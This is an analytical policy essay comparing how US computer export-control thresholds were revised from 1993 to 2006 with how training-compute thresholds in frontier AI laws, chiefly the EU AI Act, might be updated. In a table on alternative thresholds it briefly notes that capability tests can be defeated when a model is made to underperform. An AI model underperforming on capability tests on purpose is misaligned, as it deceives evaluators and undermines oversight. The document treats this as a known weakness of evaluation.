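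In early 1993 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, about the power of a home computer that cost roughly $1,000. Machines of 195 MTOPS or more counted as supercomputers and faced stricter controls. That September the Clinton administration raised the licence threshold to 194 MTOPS and announced a new supercomputer threshold of 2,000, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). Japan, which had an agreement with the United States on supercomputer exports, protested and raised its own supercomputer threshold only to 1,500. The Commerce Department also used 1,500 from 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

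In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers, and it took effect in January 1996. Exports to close allies in Tier 1 no longer needed licences. Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Most of the later argument was about Tier 3, about 50 countries including Russia, China and India, which had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

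| Announced | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Controls on widely sold machines do not work |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The speed of technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Mass sales of servers and workstations |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Governments can no longer control hardware effectively |
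| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | The old formula was outdated and fast clusters were widely available |

The limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 in July 1999, and the administration dropped the distinction between military and civilian buyers in August 2000. In January 2001 it merged the first two tiers and ended licensing for both.

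Presidents gave much the same reason each time. Clinton's *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls* (1995) argued that regulating machines already on sale abroad burdened exporters without improving security. His *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999) pointed to the "extraordinarily rapid rate" of change in the industry. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) cited the millions of servers and workstations sold every year.

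Ordinary computers outgrew the 2,000 MTOPS limit. In July 1999 the president's chief of staff said that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed that level by autumn, according to a transcript from the Bureau of Export Administration, then the Commerce Department's export control office. By 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the limit would have covered nearly every new computer on sale if it had still applied.

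However, the limits rose by more than drift required, at least when measured from 1993. The original limit of 12.5 equaled one good home computer, while the 2002 limit of 190,000 equaled 16 to 32 of the desktops on sale in 2004.

Officials also forgot some numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that the office, by then renamed, had repeatedly overlooked a 500 MTOPS cut-off in its licensing procedures when it raised the main limits. The office also had a separate anti-terrorism limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the rating of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. That limit mattered less because the United States meant to sell hardly any computers to the countries concerned.

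### Congress adds a waiting period

The 1996 limits quickly reduced licensing. Commerce issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In the same period, exporters illegally sent 17 American computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

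Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, which Clinton signed on 18 November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters now had to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency, and if any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The rule the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) issued in February covered machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, many of which civilian buyers had been able to get without review.

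The national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had warned that the notices could create a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* pointed out that American companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, by the Commerce Department's own account.

The president could change the figure of 2,000, but only after sending Congress a report. Under the text printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the report had to cover three subjects:

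- how far other countries already sold computers between the old level and the new one;
- every potential military use of computers at the new level;
- how those uses would affect US national security.

The new level took effect after a waiting period, originally six months. Congress did not have to approve the change, and could stop it only by passing a law.

The six-month wait to change the notice level was long for the computer market. In August 2000 the administration called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level for the next six months", in a statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute. It could raise the licence limit at once, but the matching notice level could not take effect until 26 February 2001, as those six months were ending. By then the president had already announced an increase to 85,000 MTOPS. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, and the next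 president's increase, announced on 2 January 2002, took effect on 5 March. Two months is very fast compared with the years that the EPA or the Department of Energy usually needs to revise a standard.

### The auditors' criticism

GAO reviewed the increases for Congress and found them poorly justified under both Clinton and George W. Bush. The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 soon would be. GAO found no empirical evidence in the study to support this. Its own enquiries suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions, because Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar export controls. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at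 2,000 MTOPS, when the study put the lowest controllable level at least twice as high.

Later reports to Congress did not meet the 1997 Act's requirements. The August 2000 report discussed 22 military uses, while a government-sponsored study listed 172 at or below the new limit, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made similar complaints about the increase to 85,000.

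The increase to 190,000 had the weakest justification. The administration told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would reach about that speed. GAO contacted all ten and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that by May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server. The forecast had come from the industry. Commerce had not done its own formal study of foreign supply, and officials said the industry had made its case informally.

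The Commerce Department replied that it had consulted other agencies, foreign governments and companies, and it argued that the Act's "static review criteria" did not account for where the market was heading. It conceded that the new servers might have arrived more slowly than expected. The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but said that governments could no longer control fast computers effectively, even with better paperwork.

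Computers rated at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the US military's computing needs, a figure that both GAO and the State Department used to support their arguments. GAO argued that the administration should therefore have examined the security risk much more carefully before freeing those computers from export controls. The State Department concluded that most military work ran on computers too common to restrict, so a foreign weapons designer without a faster machine would only have to wait somewhat longer for results.

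The State Department's argument is plausible for many tasks, since engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a machine rated at only 958 MTOPS. But it supports abolishing the limit or narrowing it to the rarest machines, and does not explain why 190,000 was the right figure. Defence officials told GAO that the figure reflected the market and what the administration thought it could control, not the machines' military uses.

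### Why the number only went up

Companies had a strong interest in each increase and supplied much of the information behind it. In 1993 an alliance of 13 computer makers spent six weeks sending chief executives to Washington to warn that tens of thousands of new machines would ship later that year and overwhelm Commerce with licence applications. The administration adopted both numbers the alliance had asked for, and expected to free about $24 billion of exports from licensing. The trade association CCIA (2000) welcomed the 12,300 limit as "a temporary reprieve" and hoped the government would keep responding to technology and markets. In August 2001 another industry coalition wrote to Commerce asking for a higher limit. Commerce and Defense officials confirmed that this letter prompted the formal review. Commerce later said the letter was not the only reason, since most of the other countries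 that coordinated export controls wanted to drop them on computers altogether.

The companies mainly argued that foreign rivals would take the sales. There was little evidence of this for the fastest machines. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more to China, Russia or India in 2001. That year American exporters made only 16 licence applications at that level, and Commerce approved all but one. The argument was much stronger for ordinary computers that had become fast enough to exceed the limit, because many countries made them.

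No organised group pressed as hard for a lower number. The Defense Department did not complete the studies Congress had ordered on how exported technology affected national security, and GAO could only publish its findings. In the Act, Congress seemed to assume that the number would rise, since it asked about computers "between" the old level and the new one. The only tightening in these years was the 1997 notice requirement, which Congress imposed by law.

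Drift would have forced any regulator to make some increases, so a number that only rises is not in itself a sign that an industry has captured its regulator. The case for industry influence depends mainly on the 2002 increase, for which Commerce relied on an industry forecast that it did not test and that turned out to be wrong.

### When the measure itself goes out of date

MTOPS suited the single large machines of the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, anyone could link many ordinary computers into a cluster to work on one problem. GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 would add up to 70,000 MTOPS, ignoring the losses from linking machines. A buyer in China or India could get those processors without a licence.

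Even Defense Department officials disagreed about how much this undermined the controls. Some thought clusters had made all the limits pointless. Others, including the department's intelligence agency, thought the countries concerned still had serious trouble building clusters. Experts at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO therefore argued in 2002 that a higher limit would let countries buy ready-made machines they had struggled to assemble. This argument is in some tension with GAO's finding in 2000 that the controls were ineffective, though a control that fails to stop a determined buyer can still make the buyer's work harder.

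The formula was also poor at ranking single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor and memory. It counted simple operations that cheap chips performed well, which could overstate their power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It could also give a collection of ordinary processors the same rating as a specialised vector supercomputer, which performs one operation on many numbers at once and was much more useful for some military work.

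The Stanford study had already called MTOPS a poor basis for controls in 1995, but the measure lasted another decade, partly because the alternatives also had faults and partly because the 1997 Act wrote MTOPS into law. In January 2001 the White House announced in *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) that it would prefer to remove most hardware controls, and asked Congress to repeal the provisions that prevented this. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003.

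In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, agreed on a replacement formula called adjusted peak performance. It multiplies the rate at which a computer performs high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops, and an ordinary cluster needed one only above 2.5.

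The new unit made it hard to see how much the strictness of the limit had changed, because 0.75 could not be compared directly with 190,000. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) therefore compared actual machines. It found that Commerce had licensed 29 computers for Tier 3 countries between the 2002 increase and the end of 2005, and that only one of them would still have needed a licence under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that many of the 29 were already becoming obsolete. Commerce had since approved two more machines above the limit and expected applications to rise again as technology advanced. Neither department could document why it had chosen 0.75.

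The legal basis for the switch was also uncertain. In 2002 the Secretary of Commerce had told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require amending the statute. Congress did not amend it, and the Act still defines the limit in MTOPS. In February 2006 President Bush reported the new formula and limit to Congress under the old procedure, and Commerce put them into force in April. Exporters had little reason to sue over a change that freed most of their sales. A regulator that did the same to tighten a rule would probably face a lawsuit, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would decide independently whether the statute allowed it.

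## What it means to keep a compute threshold up to date

The US export limits of the 1990s were based on a computer's speed. Frontier AI laws mostly base their thresholds on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Presidents only ever had reason to raise the export limits, but a compute threshold may need to rise because companies train larger models every year, or fall because they learn to get the same ability from less compute.

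### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), mainly multiplications and additions, that computers perform to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the model's developer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains why lawmakers chose training compute as the measure. Models trained with more compute generally perform better. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them.

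The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct itself. Only active parameters count, because some models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

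6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. A fuller calculation that allows for long texts differs by only about 6 per cent.

The estimate can be checked against the hardware used. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a typical rate, they would have needed about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that large training runs usually last. For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

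Most developers publish much less about their training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision. When it has to infer compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can decide whether the law applies to a model near the threshold, though it matters little for one far above it. Regulators could ask cloud companies for their records, although about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

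### Two opposite updates

The EU's legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Suppose they had wanted the threshold to keep pace with AI for the next three years.

If the aim is to follow the frontier, a compute threshold must rise as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that growth at about five times a year. That is 125 times over three years, so the threshold should now be about 1.3 × 10^27.

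A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability must fall as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that equally good models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. Over three years that is a factor of 27, so a threshold originally set at 10^25 FLOP should now be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, and the law's threshold, still 10^25, lies between them. The table shows how much the answers depend on the assumed rate.

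| Aim | Assumed yearly change | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the frontier | Largest runs grow 4 times | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Follow the frontier | Largest runs grow 5 times | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Follow the frontier | Largest runs grow 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Hold a level of capability | Compute needed falls 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Hold a level of capability | Compute needed falls 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
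| Hold a level of capability | Compute needed falls 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Hold a level of capability | Compute needed falls 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The growth range of four to six times a year comes from Epoch AI. Researchers disagree far more about efficiency. The lowest figure comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which held the data and model size fixed. That leaves out gains from better data, which may account for most of the progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The Epoch AI work also concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and that all such estimates are very uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three times a year, but it measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

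The highest figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any developer has used to match a given test score, so its figure probably includes gains from copying stronger models and from training aimed at the tests. It is hard to believe that this rate could last three years, because the threshold would then have to fall to 4.6 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in a day or two.

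The size of the largest training run is also harder to determine than the growth rate suggests. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold was a fifth of the record. In July 2026 the largest run that Epoch AI could identify was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Keeping the threshold at a fifth of the record would put it at 10^26, less than a tenth of the figure from the growth trend. The known record had barely moved since xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Companies may have trained much larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute, or growth at the very top may have slowed, and a regulator relying on public information could not tell which.

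A legislature could avoid the problem by writing a yearly multiplier into the law, but training compute may not keep growing at the current rate. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach its economic limit, about nine months, around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, half the rate for the largest training runs.

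### Which update lawmakers should want

Erben and colleagues favour a threshold that follows the frontier and identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Lowering it to keep covering the same level of capability would bring in many more older models, since developers once used a great deal of compute to train models that are weak by today's standards. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. A law could exempt models trained before a certain date, but this would make the rules more complicated.

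The argument for keeping the threshold at a fixed level of capability is that a dangerous ability remains dangerous when better models appear. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after it drops out of the top 20. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, for example by using newer AI systems for defence, and that the EU can designate a risky model individually even if it falls below the threshold. The second reply is stronger, but it relies on officials noticing the model.

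A compute threshold can miss a model while covering a weaker one. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was the best openly available model of its kind and used a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. That puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, while Llama 3 is well above it.

Raising a compute threshold narrows the law's scope, and lowering it widens the scope. Leaving it unchanged has some of both effects because of threshold drift. The law covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while it misses efficient new ones that are just as capable.

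### How many models a fixed number covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how many models would exceed each threshold. It assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–23. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, beside Epoch AI's actual counts.

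| Date | Forecast above 10^25 | Counted above 10^25 | Forecast above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 24 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | – | 33, and 22 uncertain | – |
| End of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | – | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | – | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | – | 81 (45–148) |

The mid-2025 count of 33 fits the forecast path, and would still fit if it included some of the 22 uncertain models. But it is an early point on a curve that steepens later, so it is weak evidence about 2028. Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020–23 and found that every observed count fell within their intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they used data from the same years to build the model.

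Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for almost the same date, but both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI counts a model and the versions built on it as one model, so a regulator that counted each version separately would get a larger number.

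Erben and colleagues made their own projection of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models, a range too wide for deciding how many staff a regulator needs.

A law could cover fewer models than any of these forecasts predicts, because some developers do not offer their models in the EU. It could also cover more if companies that modify someone else's model take on duties of their own.

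A threshold can move with the frontier if it is defined relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of that run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan for that workload, although the 90 per cent intervals run from 6 to 35.

### Three ways to revise the number

Erben and colleagues compare three procedures for updating a threshold.

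The law could set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth, so that it would move without any decision by officials. Developers would find it hard to plan, since a rival's announcement could change their legal duties. They could also manipulate the threshold. If the record were 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A company that disclosed a run ten times larger than the record would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and free most of its own older models, while companies that kept their runs secret would keep the threshold lower. The formula also ignores efficiency, so the threshold can only follow the frontier.

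Officials could review the threshold on fixed dates, once or twice a year, after consulting companies and experts. This would give them time to weigh evidence about risk and the regulator's workload. However, companies could time their releases and disclosures around the reviews, and an unexpected advance might come just after one. The threshold would also have to last until the next review. If reviews were six months apart, officials would have to allow for the compute used in the largest training runs to roughly double in between.

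A permanent office or scientific panel could continuously assess the technology and change the threshold when needed. It would build up expertise that an occasional committee lacks, and could respond quickly. But it would need money and skilled staff. Companies could become subject to the rules at short notice, and would still have an incentive to disclose information selectively.

The study "gravitate[s] towards" continuous assessment, though its summary recommends reviews twice a year. The two are compatible if the expert body also has to hold the reviews, and the study allows for combinations. But it gives too little weight to the main advantage of a fixed date, which is that everyone can see when officials have missed it. A duty to assess continuously is no easier to enforce than a duty to review a rule "from time to time". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper,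 Bailey and Schreier, 2025) also recommends updates every three or six months. Even the slower schedule would be ten times as frequent as the EPA's air quality reviews, nearly all of which have run late.

### Does training compute still track capability?

A model can now gain ability after training by reasoning at length before it answers or by trying a problem many times. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that developers were running short of good text for pretraining, the long first stage of training, and were turning to reasoning instead. Laws based on the size of the training run would then become less effective while AI kept improving.

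Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs were still growing about fivefold a year in late 2026, but developers have also added a great deal of computing to run models after training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the threshold rules don't cover computing at the time of use. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. Those figures are illustrative, but a gap that size would move a model from well above the EU threshold to well below it. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen.

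Erben and colleagues reply that computation run by a model's users falls outside a rule aimed at developers, but that computation from the same techniques should count when a developer uses them in training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the search would cut the total more than 500-fold.

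Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, raises the similar question of whether to count the stronger model's compute. Casper and colleagues would count it. They note that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek had used to train V3. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave such compute out, because a developer can use the same outputs to train many models and nobody can say how much of the original compute to assign to each. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the EU law, whose preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities to count.

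Reusing whole models also makes compute harder to count. If a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total could be 10^26 if all ten are added together, or 10^25 if only the largest counts. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, and concede that a developer could hide compute this way. Casper and colleagues would exempt models that anyone can download free, but suggest an exception for those the same developer released in the previous six months. Without that exception, a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

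Small additions of compute can also matter. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, further training with about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. Small models that improve this way still tend to lack the broader reasoning ability of large ones.

These objections weaken a threshold meant to mark a level of capability more than they weaken one meant to identify the leading companies. A threshold for a fixed capability requires a reliable estimate of how much compute produces that capability, and each new technique changes the amount. A company with the most computing power can use the same techniques as everyone else, so its largest models should usually remain among the most capable. The exception would be a company that stopped training large models and kept improving an old one with little additional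 compute. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would no longer work for either purpose if this became the norm, but they saw no sign of it in 2025.

### Capability tests, users and money

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, compares several kinds of threshold. It advises lawmakers to start with the rule's purpose, then ask when officials can know the figure and whether outsiders can check it.

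| Measure | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Misses gains in efficiency and reasoning at the time of use |
| Capability tests | After training | Developers can make a model underperform |
| Number of users | After release | Misses a dangerous model with few users |
| Training cost | Before training, as an estimate | No agreed way to count it |
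| Developer's size or revenue | At any time | Misses small firms with capable models |

Capability tests are the closest measure of what lawmakers care about, and would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. But scores vary with the wording of the questions, and a model may fail a test because the testers did not know how to draw out the ability. Tests also cannot trigger duties that apply before or during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft. They therefore work better as a second step for models near or below the compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

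*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model. A biased model that hundreds of millions of people consult can do widespread harm even if it is far from the frontier.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on a developer's size, because DeepSeek was a small company with an influential model, while a huge firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. They also observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were small by measures such as headcount. A threshold based on spending would now easily cover both. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A spending threshold would still miss a developer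 that builds a capable model cheaply.

Thresholds set in money also go out of date. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a threshold that only the leading developers cross today may soon cover the developers behind them. The falling price of computing has the opposite effect. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and assume that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. After three years, the same $7 million would pay for about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A fixed cost threshold therefore allows more compute each year, but the compute used in the largest runs grows far faster.

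Casper and colleagues would bring a model under the law if it exceeded either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. Developers would find it harder to stay under both than under one. They can keep costs down by generating training data with machines, but this takes a lot of computing, or they can keep compute down by paying people to write the data.

Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to change the measure as well as the number. A legislature that wants to allow this should say so expressly. Congress did not do so when it wrote MTOPS into the computer export rules.

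## Frontier AI laws compared

The European Union lets its executive, the European Commission, change the compute threshold in its AI Act, and South Korea's government sets its threshold by decree. California and New York ask an agency for advice but leave the decision to the legislature. Two US federal rules also had updating procedures, but the government withdrew one after less than fifteen months and the other after four months. As of December 2026, the EU and California thresholds have not changed since their legislatures adopted them.

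### Who falls under the EU's rules

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

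Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model can come under these duties in three ways:

- suitable tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities";
- its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, in which case the law presumes that it has such capabilities;
- the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

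A developer has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, once a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will (recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Under Article 52, the developer can argue in the notification that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

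Designation allows the Act to cover efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3, which probably fell below the threshold. An annex lists what the Commission must consider, including a model's size, its training data and its number of business users, and the Commission can amend that list. The scientific panel can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

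The Act sets no compute threshold for the broader category of general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough indicator that a model belongs in this category. The Commission can revise its guidelines at any time without giving the European Parliament or the national governments a chance to object, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

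### A duty to update with no date

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". This wording creates a duty, but the Commission itself initially decides when a change is necessary.

The article does not specify whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold, and the two developments it gives as examples of what might justify a change could support either. "Algorithmic improvements" are a reason to lower it. "Increased hardware efficiency" lets more companies train models with 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise it.

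Under Article 97, as restated in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change the Commission adopts takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to make such changes lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

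If the Commission does nothing, the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP and covers more models each year, so the affected companies have a reason to demand an update.

Another EU institution or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for defining which chemicals in biocides disrupt hormones. The breach was clear because that law set a date. Anyone suing over Article 51(3) would instead have to prove that a change had become necessary, and experts disagree on whether the threshold should rise or fall.

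### Pressure to raise the number

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption, although Article 52 already provides a narrow one. The same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, went further and asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

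The Commission planned to brief national governments' representatives on the threshold at an AI Board meeting that September. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law. That was a sensible precaution, since including the threshold in a legislative package would have made it subject to bargaining.

Since then the Commission has moved slowly. In February 2026 the press obtained an internal plan that "tentatively scheduled" a change to the threshold for 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged it to act and tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026 and heard a survey of technological developments,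 but a summary of the meeting records no decision on the threshold (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Even a change adopted in December would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

Limited staffing is a good argument for a higher compute threshold. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Kumar and Manning expect 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 but only 24 above 10^26, which the unit could examine much more closely.

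The order of the Commission's changes matters, though, because the internal plan that scheduled a new compute threshold also postponed work on the qualitative criteria for systemic risk. On those forecasts, raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from about two-thirds of the models above 10^25. The Commission would then rely on designation to cover any dangerous models in that group, before it had explained how it would identify them.

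A compute threshold also works only if the AI Office can trust the figures developers report. In November 2026 three civil society groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the capacity to check developers' declarations, because the most demanding duties depend on them. The Commission's research centre had already published possible methods in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. These include comparing separate measurements of the same training run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

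### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The package took effect on 27 July 2026 and makes 43 numbered changes. None of them alters the compute threshold, the procedure for classifying models or the Act's general review clause. The article on delegated powers still gives the Commission authority over the threshold.

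The package did postpone other rules. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council say they acted because late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

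The default outcome helps explain why this package moved so much faster than the threshold. If legislators had done nothing, stricter rules would have applied from 2 August, so companies and governments that wanted a delay had a firm deadline. The package took effect six days before that date, while a decision on the threshold has no comparable deadline.

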